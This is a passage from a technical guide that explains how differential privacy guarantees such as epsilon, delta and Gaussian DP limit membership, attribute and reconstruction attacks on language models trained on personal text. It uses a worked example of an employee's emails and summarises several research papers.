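| Text in VaultGemma's training data | Sequences | Limit on ε | Factor e^ε | Limit on δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short document, sampled once | 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1 in 9 billion |
| Document that fills five sequences, sampled once | 5 | 10 | about 22,000 | 1 in 2.6 million |
| Short document, sampled seven times | 7 | 14 | about 1.2 million | 1 in 48,000 |
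| Any text spread over 13 sequences | 13 | 26 | about 196 billion | above 1 |

A delta above 1 guarantees nothing, so the simple rule stops being useful at 13 sequences. A five-sequence document that Google sampled seven times would account for 35 sequences.

These are worst-case limits, and real attackers may fall far short of them. A better calculation can also avoid the growth in delta. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) calculates the exact group guarantee for DP-SGD by counting how many of the k records are likely to land in the same batch. With 2,000 steps, a sampling rate of 0.01, σ = 1 and δ fixed at one in a million, a widely used program based on a simple rule returned an infinite epsilon for groups of nine or more, while the exact epsilon grew almost in proportion to group size.

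But Ganesh also used k times the single-record epsilon as a lower limit on the exact epsilon for k records at the same delta. If VaultGemma's epsilon for one sequence is exactly 2, better accounting will not bring the epsilon for seven copies below 14 at that delta.

*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves that multiplying epsilon by the number of copies is still loose in another respect. The paper considers how much a test's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, can differ between a model trained on k copies of a text and one trained on none. For two copies at ε = 1 and δ = 0, doubling epsilon gives a limit of 0.762 on this difference, but the true maximum is 0.632. The simple method ignores that the guarantee must also hold for the dataset with just one copy.

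Alice would get little reassurance from their formula about seven copies at ε = 2. It lowers the limit only from 0.999998 to 0.9994, and it assumes a delta of zero, while VaultGemma's delta is greater than zero.

According to Google's announcement, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in a single training sequence, but it can generally supply one that occurs in many. Consistent with this, Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, found that VaultGemma correctly completed 7.6 percent of test sequences that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text.

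### Near-duplicates

A developer can delete exact copies before training, which makes k smaller, but much of the repetition in email is inexact. A colleague's reply may quote Alice's whole message under a new first line, and a forwarded copy has a different header. Each version is a separate record, and the group limit applies even when the versions differ.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured how much near-copies reveal about one another in models trained without differential privacy. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on news articles, 200 of which had near-copies in the collection. They then ran a membership test on articles they had left out of training while keeping a near-copy in. They had set the test to wrongly flag only 1 percent of absent articles as training data, but it flagged 99.7 percent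 of the articles whose near-copy was in training.

Standard software for removing near-copies did not solve the problem, because it removed only articles whose five-token phrases overlapped by 80 percent or more. After retraining, near-copies with an overlap of 50 to 80 percent still made the test flag 92 to 99 percent of the articles missing from the training data, although the test was set to produce 5 percent false alarms. Paraphrases in different words raised the rate only to 10 percent, so shared wording affected the test much more than shared meaning.

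These are false alarms for someone trying to prove that a model trained on a particular article. For Alice, they mean that the model could still recognize her email from her colleague's reply even if the company deleted the email. A guarantee for one email does not prevent this, because it compares two models that both trained on the reply.

### One person as the record

User-level differential privacy treats all of one person's text as a single record, so it would cover all fifty of Alice's signatures. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that most evaluations of language models have instead protected each text separately. Under that approach, people who write more get less protection. In the paper's Enron training data, the median sender had 2 records and the busiest had 5,049. At ε = 8 per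 record, the simple group limit is 16 for the median sender and more than 40,000 for the busiest.

A company can provide a user-level guarantee in two ways. It can keep at most k records from each person and train as usual, with enough extra noise to protect a group of k. Or it can change DP-SGD so that each step samples people instead of texts. The algorithm averages the gradients from a few of each person's texts, clips that average to length C, sums the clipped averages, and adds noise. Alice can move the sum by at most C in any step, however much she has written.

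Either way, the model learns less. With a limit of ten records per person, the first method discards 5,039 records from the busiest Enron sender. A higher limit keeps more data but requires more noise. Based on extensive experiments, *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) recommends setting the limit for this method at the median number of records per person. The median for Enron is only two, but Chua and colleagues got better results there with limits of five or ten, so the best limit seems to depend on the data.

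Chua and colleagues measured the loss in model quality using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each point, so lower is better. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model and compared the two methods at the same user-level epsilon.

| Enron email, one sender as the record (Chua and colleagues) | ε = 8 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on records, with extra noise | 28.5 | 31.0 | 33.5 |
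| Sampling people | 28.3 | 31.0 | 33.4 |

Sampling people without noise gave a perplexity of 18.6, so even ε = 8 made the model much worse at predicting email. Perplexity rose less on a collection of book summaries where a whole book counted as one record, from 24.1 without noise to 27.0 at ε = 8.

User-level training gained a reputation for being impractical partly because its guarantees were poorly calculated. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) calculates the exact guarantee for the first method and shows that epsilon grows almost in proportion to the limit on records. The epsilon calculated with the older generic rule grew exponentially, so developers who relied on it added far more noise than they needed.

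Charles and colleagues then fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on data from hundreds of thousands of users. Both methods improved the model, and sampling people usually worked better. Companies that want to train on private text can therefore protect all of a person's texts together instead of one text at a time, although the model will be less accurate than one trained without noise.

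Google did not use user-level privacy for VaultGemma, whose training data came from web documents, code and scientific articles. Sinha and McKenna call the sequence a natural unit for that mixture, but think user-level privacy is better where data clearly belong to particular users. The emails held by Alice's employer are data of this kind, since every email has a sender.

### What other people wrote about Alice

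Even a guarantee that covers everything Alice wrote does not cover what her colleagues wrote about her. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes hiding who contributed a text from hiding whom the text is about. In the paper's example, the sentence "Jane Doe was diagnosed with cancer" circulates within a small group. Differential privacy can hide whether any particular member contributed it, while the model still reveals the diagnosis.

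Suppose six colleagues each mention Jane's diagnosis in an email, and the company trains at ε = 8 per sender. The guarantee compares the model with one trained without one sender's emails, but that model would still be trained on at least five colleagues' emails about the diagnosis. A guarantee covering all six senders as a group would have a simple limit of ε = 48 (6 × 8). If Jane's own emails don't mention the diagnosis, removing them would leave every mention of it in the training data.

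Lukas and colleagues think hiding the contributor is still a reasonable substitute in many cases, because people do not share sensitive facts widely. If only one person has written about a diagnosis, hiding that person's contribution also hides the diagnosis. This works less well for a home address that a whole department has shared. In their experiments, models trained with differential privacy for each sentence still leaked about 3 percent of personal identifiers.

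A group guarantee can protect a secret that several people share, but developers rarely know in advance which people share one, or how many. If they assume a very large group, they have to add so much noise that the model becomes much less useful.

An email at least lists its sender and recipients. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee that attributes each message to all of them. If Alice writes to Bob about his recovery from surgery, then under a guarantee based on senders, the message is part of Alice's record only. Under the wider definition, it is also part of Bob's record, and the guarantee covers the contents of every email he sent or received.

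The wider definition does not formally hide who wrote to whom, because neighbouring datasets have the same senders and recipients and differ only in the text of the emails. The training method uses the pattern of correspondence only to choose which emails to include. Ganesh and colleagues think a practical attack on this pattern is unlikely, but they leave the question open.

Limiting each person's contribution also becomes harder, because an email counts towards the limit of everyone on it. In an example with five emails among four people, Bob sent or received four of them. If the limit is two emails per person, the company can train on at most three of the five, two with Bob and one without.

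For a large company, finding the largest permitted set of emails can take too long to be practical, so Ganesh and colleagues use a faster method that may miss some. This method tends to select emails with fewer recipients, so the model may learn less from group discussions.

None of this protects Alice if Bob tells Carol about Alice's illness in an email that Alice neither sent nor received. In principle, the company could also attribute emails to the people they mention, but it would first have to identify all of those people, including anyone referred to only as "she" or "the new engineer".

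### Several models trained on the same data

Retraining on the same records raises the total epsilon, because attackers can compare the models. If the company retrains its model every quarter at ε = 8 and keeps Alice's emails in the data, the total after a year is 32 under basic composition, which adds the four epsilons.

In *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on models trained without differential privacy. They trained separate models for different tasks on the same data and combined the models' responses in one membership attack. In one experiment, the chance that the attack ranked a random training record above a random record not used in training rose from 0.656 with three models to 0.782 with six. Guessing would give 0.5.

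Combining models helped the attack more when their tasks differed, because each model had memorized different things about the data. Differential privacy weakened the combined attack, but the attack still did better than attacks on single models. Alice should therefore ask about every model her employer has trained on her email and released, including a spam filter or a program that sorts messages by topic.

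### Private fine-tuning on a non-private base model

Composition also applies across stages of training when each stage has a guarantee. Suppose the company starts from VaultGemma and fine-tunes it on staff email at ε = 8. For a message that appears in one pretraining sequence and one email, the simple total is 2 + 8 = 10, and the deltas also add.

Most companies fine-tune a base model that its developer pretrained without differential privacy, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. If the pretraining data included Alice's forum message with her phone number, the company's ε = 8 does not cover that message. The guarantee compares fine-tuning with and without one of her emails, and both runs start from a base model that may already have memorized the number.

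Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling a model private when only its fine-tuning used differential privacy can create a false sense of security. Noise added during fine-tuning does not erase what the model memorized earlier, and if the parameters are public, attackers can examine them directly. This was one of their reasons for pretraining VaultGemma with differential privacy, since pretraining uses most of a language model's data.

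The company's guarantee for the emails still holds, however much the base model has memorized, as long as the emails were not in the pretraining data. If the base model had trained on an email that someone posted on the web, no finite epsilon would cover both uses of that email.

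## Turn epsilon into a limit on membership and attribute inference

Once Alice knows which records her ε = 8 covers, she can calculate how well an attacker could do against one of them. She first finds the limit for membership inference, then derives limits on the other attacks from it.

### A fifty-fifty membership guess

Suppose the company flips a fair coin and includes one of Alice's emails in training only if the coin lands heads. An informed attacker, who knows everything except the coin flip, examines the model and guesses "in" or "out". Let a be the probability that the attacker guesses "in" when the email was out (a false positive), and let b be the probability that the attacker guesses "out" when it was in (a false negative).

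The models that lead the attacker to guess "in" form one of the sets S in the definition, so 1 − b ≤ e^ε · a + δ. The models that lead to a guess of "out" form another, so 1 − a ≤ e^ε · b + δ. Adding the two inequalities gives

a + b ≥ 2(1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1).

Because the coin is fair, the attacker is wrong with probability (a + b)/2 and therefore right with probability at most

(e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1).

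The table leaves out delta, which is normally too small to affect the result.

| ε | Highest chance of a correct guess | Fewest errors in 10,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 3,775 |
| 1 | 73% | 2,689 |
| 2 | 88% | 1,192 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 67 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 3 |

At ε = 8, this formula guarantees Alice almost no protection. The limit can't be tightened without knowing more about the algorithm, because some algorithms reach it. For example, the coin-flip survey has e^ε = 3, and if yes and no are equally common, an analyst who takes each answer at face value is right 3/4 of the time. A survey whose respondents answered falsely only about once in 3,000 times would satisfy the definition at ε = 8.

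The formula applies only to even starting odds. At ε = 2 and δ = 0, an attacker who initially gives the email less than a 12 percent chance of being in the data should guess "out" regardless of the model, because seeing the model can multiply the odds by at most e^2, which isn't enough to raise them above even.

### The trade-off curve

DP-SGD protects records much better than a survey with the same epsilon, but a single epsilon and delta can't show this. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) proposed describing an algorithm by its whole trade-off curve, f. For each false-positive rate α, f(α) is the lowest false-negative rate that any membership test can reach. The true-positive rate, the share of included records that the test detects, is therefore at most 1 − f(α). With perfect privacy, f(α) = 1 − α, and a test flags included records no more often than absent ones.

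If all that is known about an algorithm is one epsilon and delta, its curve is

f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α)}.

The last two terms are the inequalities from the coin-flip game, solved for the false-negative rate.

Gaussian noise produces a different curve. Imagine that the attacker receives a single number. If Alice's email was out, the number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If it was in, the mean is μ instead. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if detecting a record is at least as hard as telling these two distributions apart from one draw. The curve is

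f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the first distribution is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A smaller μ means more privacy.

DP-SGD usually comes close to such a curve because its privacy loss is the sum of many small losses. Dong and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for such sums, similar to the standard theorem that sums of many random numbers are approximately normal. For the 10,000-step training run in which Alice's email contributed at most a quarter as much as the typical noise, μ is about 0.25.

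*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) calculates the curve for a published training run with ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001. The run trained an image classifier for 2,000 steps with σ = 9.4, using about a third of its 50,000 images at each step. Its curve is almost exactly Gaussian, with μ = 1.57.

An attacker facing this curve can keep false positives at 10 percent by guessing "in" only when the number is above 1.28, because a draw centred on 0 exceeds 1.28 one time in ten. When the record is in the data, the draw is centred on 1.57, so the attacker correctly guesses "in" with probability Φ(1.57 − 1.28), or about 61 percent. The table compares this curve with what ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001 guarantee on their own.

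| False-positive rate | Highest true-positive rate from ε and δ alone | Highest true-positive rate at μ = 1.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 30% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 99.97% | 6.4% |
| 1% | 99.97% | 22% |
| 10% | 99.97% | 61% |
| 50% | 99.98% | 94% |

If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the attacker's best threshold is halfway between 0 and 1.57, which gives the right answer 78 percent of the time. That is still a substantial leak, but far below the 99.97 percent in the first table.

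The low false-positive rates matter most to an attacker searching for a few members among many candidates. Suppose 100 of 10,000 emails were in the training data. With a false-positive rate of 10 percent, the attacker could find up to 61 of the 100 but would also flag 990 of the 9,900 other emails. At 0.1 percent, the attacker would flag about 10 of the others but find at most 6 of the 100.

Alice can't derive μ from ε = 8 alone. Gomez and colleagues prove that for any epsilon and any delta above zero, some algorithm satisfies the (ε, δ) guarantee but has no finite μ, such as one that occasionally publishes a record outright. The developer has to compute the full privacy curve with a modern privacy accountant and then find the smallest μ whose bound holds at every false-positive rate, which takes seconds.

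How closely a Gaussian curve fits depends on the training run. As a rule of thumb, Gomez and colleagues say that μ overstates an attacker's largest possible advantage by at most 2 percentage points when σ is at least 2 and training runs for at least 400 steps. Fine-tuning often uses less noise. Kulynych and colleagues used σ between 0.57 and 0.75 when they fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews, with epsilons from 3.95 down to 1.45. A correctly computed μ is still a valid limit for such runs, but it may overstate the risk, and the full curve would be more informative.

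If the curve is exactly Gaussian and δ = 0.00001, an ε of 1 corresponds to a μ of about 0.27, an ε of 2 to 0.50, and an ε of 8 to 1.67. An attacker choosing between two equally likely answers can then be right at most 55, 60 and 80 percent of the time, respectively. The image classifier's μ was 1.57, below 1.67, so it was a little more private than its reported epsilon suggests.

### Why two algorithms with the same epsilon and delta can differ

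Most private algorithms satisfy many pairs of epsilon and delta, since a larger delta allows a smaller epsilon, but developers usually report only one pair. *Beyond the Calibration Point* (Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues, 2024) shows that two algorithms with the same reported pair can still protect people differently, because their trade-off curves cross.

For example, randomized response at ε = 8 and Gaussian noise at μ = 1.67 both satisfy ε = 8 with δ = 0.00001. If a record is equally likely to be included or not, an attacker could correctly guess whether it was included 99.97 percent of the time against randomized response, but only 80 percent of the time against Gaussian noise. At a false-positive rate of one in a billion, however, the attacker could detect about 3 in a million included records with randomized response and about 7.5 in a million with Gaussian noise. Which algorithm is more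 private therefore depends on how many false positives the attacker can tolerate.

This also affects developers who never change the type of noise. Suppose the company moves to larger batches to fully use its hardware, and raises σ to keep epsilon at 8. According to Kaissis and colleagues, this changes the guarantee everywhere except at the reported pair, and can weaken protection against reconstruction.

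Epsilons calculated at different deltas are even harder to compare. In Gomez and colleagues' conversion table, Gaussian noise with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁹ has μ = 1.26, while ε = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁵ gives μ = 1.31, so the algorithm with the higher epsilon is more private. Developers commonly set delta according to the size of the dataset, so this problem can arise when comparing models trained on different data. Gomez and colleagues therefore want developers to report μ, which is comparable across datasets.

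People who are used to epsilon then need to know which μ to ask for. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, compare μ with pure ε (epsilon with δ = 0). Pure ε limits the ratio of true to false positives to e^ε at every false-positive rate. Gaussian noise sets no fixed limit on this ratio, which at μ = 1 can reach about 9 at a false-positive rate of 1 percent and about 55 at 0.001 percent.

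The right conversion therefore depends on how much rare events matter. Kulynych and Honkela recommend μ = ε/5 as a cautious general rule and suggest μ = ε/3 where low-probability events can be ignored. Under the cautious rule, someone who would accept a pure ε of 1 would ask for a μ of about 0.2.

### One limit for several attacks

Kulynych and colleagues prove that the same curve limits attribute inference, re-identification and reconstruction. For an informed attacker,

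chance of success ≤ 1 − f(baseline).

In this setting, re-identification means finding a description that fits the target and nobody else in the data, such as a vegan concert pianist who speaks Dutch and was born on 15 March. The baseline is the chance that the attacker's best description would fit the target if the attacker had not seen the released output. Reconstruction succeeds when the attacker produces a copy that is close enough to the record by some chosen measure. Closeness is harder to define for free text than for a table.

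The proof turns any of these attacks into a membership test. A tester who knows Alice's record runs someone else's attack on the model. If the attack gets her record right, the tester guesses that it was in the training data, and otherwise guesses that it wasn't.

If the model never trained on her record, the attack can succeed no more often than the baseline, so the test's false-positive rate is at most the baseline. If the model did train on her record, the attack's success rate is the test's true-positive rate. The trade-off curve limits the true-positive rate of every membership test, so it also limits the attack's success rate. Because of the curve's shape, this limit also holds on average over all the records the attacker considers possible.

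The false-positive rates in the table for μ = 1.57 therefore also serve as baselines. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of guessing Alice's pay grade without the model, access to the model can raise that chance to at most 61 percent.

With a pure ε, the limit is the smaller of e^ε · baseline and 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − baseline). For example, Alice's email might reveal whether she has joined a union and the last four digits of her phone number. The baseline is 1/2 for union membership, which the attacker considers as likely as not, and about 1/10,000 for the digits, because all 10,000 possibilities are about equally common.

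| Secret | Baseline | Limit at ε = 2 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union membership | 50% | 93% | 99.98% |
| Last four digits | 0.01% | 0.07% | 30% |

At the same epsilon, the union secret is almost unprotected and the digits are fairly well protected, because the attacker needs much more evidence to single out one possibility among 10,000. Knowing the curve lowers the limit further, mainly at high epsilons. At μ = 1.57, the limit for the digits falls from 30 percent to 1.6 percent, but at ε = 2, a Gaussian curve with μ = 0.50 lowers it only from 0.074 to 0.064 percent.

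These limits apply to a single record, so copies of the digits in other records weaken them.

Kulynych and colleagues warn that a developer can make a release look safer than it is by assuming too low a baseline. If the company gives each department a block of ten phone extensions, an attacker who knows Alice's department starts at 10 percent, not 0.01 percent, and the limit at μ = 1.57 rises to 61 percent. For HIV status in medical data, Kulynych and colleagues note that a marketer with no particular target might guess from the rate in the general population, while a journalist investigating one patient could also use that patient's age and other public details. For a public release, where the attacker could be anyone, they suggest using the largest possible gain over all baselines.

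### Replacing a record and removing it

The limit of 93 percent for union membership at ε = 2 holds whether neighbouring datasets are defined by adding, removing or replacing a record. If they are defined by replacing one, the limit can be lowered to 88 percent.

Two datasets that differ only in whether Alice's email says she has joined the union are neighbours under the replace-one relation. Guessing which of them the model was trained on is the same problem as the fifty-fifty membership guess, so the same formula applies. With an epsilon of 2, an attacker can guess correctly with probability at most e^2/(e^2 + 1), or 88 percent.

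Under the add-or-remove relation, each of the two datasets is a neighbour of the dataset without the email, but they are not neighbours of each other. Suppose the attack would answer yes with probability p if the email were missing. If the email says she has joined, the attack must still wrongly answer no with probability at least e^(−2) · (1 − p). If it says she hasn't, the attack must wrongly answer yes with probability at least e^(−2) · p. The average of the two error rates is therefore at least e^(−2)/2, or 6.8 percent, whatever p is, so the attack can be correct at most about 93 percent of the time on average.

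Under add-or-remove, an algorithm can reach the higher limit by reporting Alice's union status correctly 93.2 percent of the time if her email was in the data and answering at random if it wasn't. At ε = 8, the difference between the two limits no longer matters for this secret, since both are above 99.9 percent.

### The 2020 Census

For the state-level 2020 Census data (ε = 10.6, δ = 10⁻¹⁰), using the full trade-off curve lowered the calculated worst-case gain from more than 99 percentage points to 52. Kulynych and colleagues also tried Rényi accounting, which tracks averages of powers of the probability ratio between neighbouring datasets, and got 73 points.

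A Gaussian curve with a worst-case gain of 52 percentage points has a μ of about 1.41. This gain occurs at a baseline of 24 percent, where the attacker's chance of success could rise to 76 percent. An attribute with four equally likely values has a similar baseline, 25 percent.

Kulynych and colleagues report a gain of less than 0.001 points for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. That figure makes sense if the attacker has to say whether a randomly chosen person has the disease. Always answering no is right 99.99 percent of the time, which leaves at most 0.01 points to gain, and the released data would almost never provide enough evidence to justify a yes.

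The result is very different for a secret with 10,000 equally likely values, where the baseline is 0.01 percent. The Gaussian curve with μ = 1.41 allows a success rate of about 1.05 percent, a gain of about 1 point. That is roughly a thousand times the published figure and more than a hundred times the baseline.

People with the disease may also care more about their own chance of exposure than about the attacker's overall accuracy. On the same curve, an attacker who wrongly flags 0.01 percent of healthy people could correctly flag up to about 1 percent of those with the disease. Among a million people, the attacker would flag about 100 healthy people and at most about one of the 100 patients.

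These figures are for the state level, one of eight geographic levels from the whole country down to the census block. For the Census Bureau's algorithm as a whole, Gomez and colleagues calculated μ = 2.702. That would allow a worst-case gain of about 82 percentage points, and a success rate of about 15 percent against a baseline of one in 10,000.

### Attribute limits that use the training data

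Changing one detail in a record often affects training less than removing the whole record, so an attribute should often be harder to infer than membership. The guarantee for DP-SGD can't reflect this, because clipping limits only the length of each gradient. *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference Attacks* (Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues, 2024) gives a contrived example in which changing one attribute reverses the direction of a gradient of maximum length. Inferring the attribute is then as easy as inferring membership, so any better limit has to depend on the data.

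Cherubin and colleagues therefore measure the effect of the attribute during training. At each step t, they take every record in the batch, try every possible value of the sensitive attribute, and calculate the clipped gradient for each value. R_t is the largest distance they find between two gradients for the same record. With L = √(R_1² + … + R_T²), the chance of correctly choosing between two equally likely values is at most about

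Φ(qL/(2σC)).

If changing the attribute could reverse a gradient of maximum length at every step, each R_t would be 2C and the limit would be Φ(q√T/σ). The same limit applies to membership inference, in which the attacker tries to tell which of two records was in the data. For q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, the limit is Φ(0.25), or 60 percent. If changing the attribute moved the gradients only a tenth as far, the limit would fall to Φ(0.025), or 51 percent.

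They tested the method on two sets of personal data. Adult contains 32,561 records from a 1994 US census dataset, and the secret was a person's age. Purchase contains the shopping histories of 197,324 customers, and the secret was whether a customer had bought a particular item. The table shows the limits for their most accurate models.

| Dataset (Cherubin and colleagues) | Attack | Highest chance of a correct fifty-fifty guess | Highest true-positive rate at 10% false positives |
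|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Attribute inference | 53% | 16% |
| Adult | Membership inference | 56% | 20% |
| Purchase | Attribute inference | 51% | 11% |
| Purchase | Membership inference | 57% | 23% |

For Purchase, the attribute limits are barely above what an attacker could achieve without the model, but the membership limits are clearly higher. A developer who needs to protect only the attribute could therefore use less noise.

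The formula is an approximation that treats the noise at all the steps as a single Gaussian. In Cherubin and colleagues' tests, the error for membership was at most 0.01 for σ of 1 or more and up to 50 passes through the data. They advise against using the formula when σ is below 1, which excludes the GPT-2 runs with σ between 0.57 and 0.75. The limit assumes the attacker sees the noisy gradients from every step, so an attacker who has only the finished model may do much worse.

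Publishing the attribute limit can reveal who was in the data, because a single unusual record may determine the largest distance. The limit does not reveal the attribute, since the calculation covers every possible value and gives the same result whichever is true. Cherubin and colleagues recommend keeping the limit private if membership is also sensitive.

The method also requires a list of possible values. Adult has 73 different ages, and calculating a gradient for each one made training much slower, although an approximation reduced the computation about tenfold. The company could use the method for a yes/no question about Alice's union membership, but not for her letter to her doctor, because nobody can list every sentence she might have written.

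## Turn epsilon into a limit on reconstructing and extracting text

Alice can get a limit on the chance that an attacker recovers a letter she wrote to her doctor, even though nobody can list every letter she might have written. The limit depends on how hard the letter would be to guess without the model.

Information theory measures this difficulty in bits. One bit settles a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely, such as whether a record was in the training data when the odds are even. Each further bit halves the remaining candidates, so finding one PIN among 10,000 equally likely ones takes log2 10,000, or 13.3 bits. Finding ten random digits takes 33.2 bits.

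At ε = 8 and δ = 0, including Alice's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 2,981. Her membership is a yes-or-no question, so a limit this loose leaves it almost unprotected. But a single guess at ten random digits starts with a 1 in 10 billion chance of being right, and multiplying that by 2,981 raises it only to about 1 in 3.4 million.

A nonzero delta adds to this limit. With δ = 0.00001, the limit from epsilon and delta alone can't be below 1 in 100,000, however long the secret is.

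### An early limit for numbers

*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (Guo, Karrer and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar argument about numerical secrets. Suppose the secret is an age between 0 and 100. At ε = 2, an attacker might guess membership correctly 88 percent of the time, but any unbiased estimate of the age has a standard deviation of at least about 20 years. Unbiased means the estimates would average out to the true age if the company repeated the training many times.

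That condition weakens the result, because a sensible attacker uses general knowledge, which biases their estimates. If the employees' ages have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10 years, someone who always answers 40 has a typical error of 10 years without looking at the model. The formula is also weak at higher epsilons, giving a standard deviation of less than one year at ε = 8.

### Reconstruction robustness

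Balle, Cherubin and Hayes proposed a definition in 2022 that covers every attacker, biased or not. It describes what the attacker already knows as a probability distribution π over the records that the target might be. The analyst chooses a measure of error, ρ, and the largest error that still counts as a success, η. A training algorithm M is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, for every set D₋ of other records and every attack R,

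Pr[ρ(Z, R(M(D₋ ∪ {Z}))) ≤ η] ≤ γ,

where Z is the target record, chosen at random according to π. For Alice's phone number, ρ could count the wrong digits, and η = 0 would require every digit to be right. For her letter, ρ could be the share of words that differ from the original.

The baseline κ is the highest probability that a single fixed guess falls within η of the target record. Changing η changes κ, so a developer who counts near misses as successes also has to count them when calculating κ.

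Hayes and colleagues calculated γ for DP-SGD directly from the noise level σ, the sampling rate q and the number of steps T. They reduced the attacker's view of training to T numbers, one for each step. If the target record is missing from the data, each number is noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the record is present, each number has mean 1 with probability q and mean 0 otherwise. The limit γ is the highest probability, with the record present, of any event whose probability without the record is at most κ. This equals 1 − f(κ), where f is the training run's trade-off curve.

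A computer can estimate the limit by simulation. With κ = 0.1, it generates a million sequences of pure noise and calculates how many times more likely each would be if the record were present. It then adds up the 100,000 highest ratios and divides by a million.

### An attack that nearly reaches the limit

Hayes and colleagues also built an attack to test whether the limit was realistic. The attacker has a shortlist of candidates, one of which is the target, and sees the noisy gradients from every step. The attack works like this:

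1. Subtract the gradients of all the other training records, which the attacker knows. What remains is noise plus the target's contribution.
2. Calculate the clipped gradient that each candidate would have produced at each step.
3. Multiply each candidate's gradient by the remainder, coordinate by coordinate, and add up the products. The total tends to be large if the two point in the same direction.
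4. Add up these scores over all the steps and choose the candidate with the highest total.

They ran the attack on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with ten candidates for each target. It came very close to the limit at ε = 1, 10 and 100. Every training step used all the images, so the trade-off curve is Gaussian, and with δ = 0.00001 the limits are about 16 percent for ε = 1, 76 percent for ε = 10 and nearly 100 percent for ε = 100. The classifier's accuracy was 62, 89 and 91 percent, respectively. At ε = 10, the model was therefore fairly accurate but had little protection against an attacker who had narrowed the target down to ten images.

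Models with the same epsilon did not always protect their records equally well. Hayes and colleagues trained models on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, for 100 steps at ε = 4. They varied the sampling rate and adjusted the noise to keep epsilon fixed. The attacker again had ten candidates.

| Sampling rate at ε = 4 (Hayes and colleagues) | Limit on success | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
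| 0.01 | about 20% | about 15% |
| 0.99 | about 35% | about 32% |

The values of ε and δ alone would give a limit of 98 percent for both rows. The figures in the first row are lower partly because, at a sampling rate of 0.01, the target has a 37 percent chance of never entering a batch in 100 steps, and the attacker can then only guess. Alice should therefore ask for the sampling rate, noise level and number of steps as well as ε.

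### Attacks without a shortlist

Reconstruction was much harder without a list of candidates. Hayes and colleagues started from a random image and adjusted it over a million steps until its gradients resembled the noisy ones from training. This attack began to work at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10, whose images are larger and more varied.

These figures come from one attack, so they do not show that an ε of 100 is safe. Hayes and colleagues compared it with another attack that used a shortlist of candidates from the start. For the comparison, they matched the image that the first attack produced to the nearest candidate on the shortlist. The first attack still did far worse, so much of its failure came from not using what an attacker might already know.

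Other tests suggest that ordinary attackers would struggle even with a shortlist. An attacker who did not subtract the other records' gradients did only slightly worse with four other training images, but no better than random guessing with 128. An older attack that used only the finished model failed at every reasonable privacy setting, even though Hayes and colleagues trained 40,000 other models for it to learn how a model's parameters depend on the target image.

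An attacker can often draw up a shortlist of candidates more easily for text than for images. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car, from which an attacker may want only the four digits on the licence plate. Someone attacking Alice's letter may want only the word after "diagnosed with", and can take the candidates from a medical dictionary. The thresholds for whole images are therefore a poor guide to the epsilon that would protect a single fact like this.

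### Limits on the average error

Bourne and Allison's *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (October 2026) proves lower bounds on the average distance between a reconstruction and the original. These bounds are useful when even a partial copy does harm. They hold for biased attackers, so they avoid the main restriction of Guo and colleagues' result.

The calculation starts with an upper limit on how many bits, on average, the training run reveals about a record. This limit depends only on the noise levels and sampling rates. The calculation also uses an estimate of how much records vary, taken from a sample of similar data. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that relates file size to quality in lossy compression, gives a minimum reconstruction error from these two quantities.

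When every training step uses all the records, training reveals at most μ²/(2 ln 2) bits of information on average. At ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, μ is about 1.67, so the limit is about 2 bits. This limit averages over all outcomes of a training run with Gaussian noise, while the 11.5 doublings at the same epsilon describe the most revealing outcome that pure ε allows.

Suppose salaries follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $20,000. An attacker who learns 2 bits about Alice's salary can reduce the typical error by a factor of at most 4, to $5,000. If her salary is instead one of 100 unrelated numbers in her record, all with the same spread, 2 bits can reduce the typical error across all of them by only 1.4 percent. But both bits could be about her salary, so the average error over a whole record can stay high even when its most sensitive part leaks.

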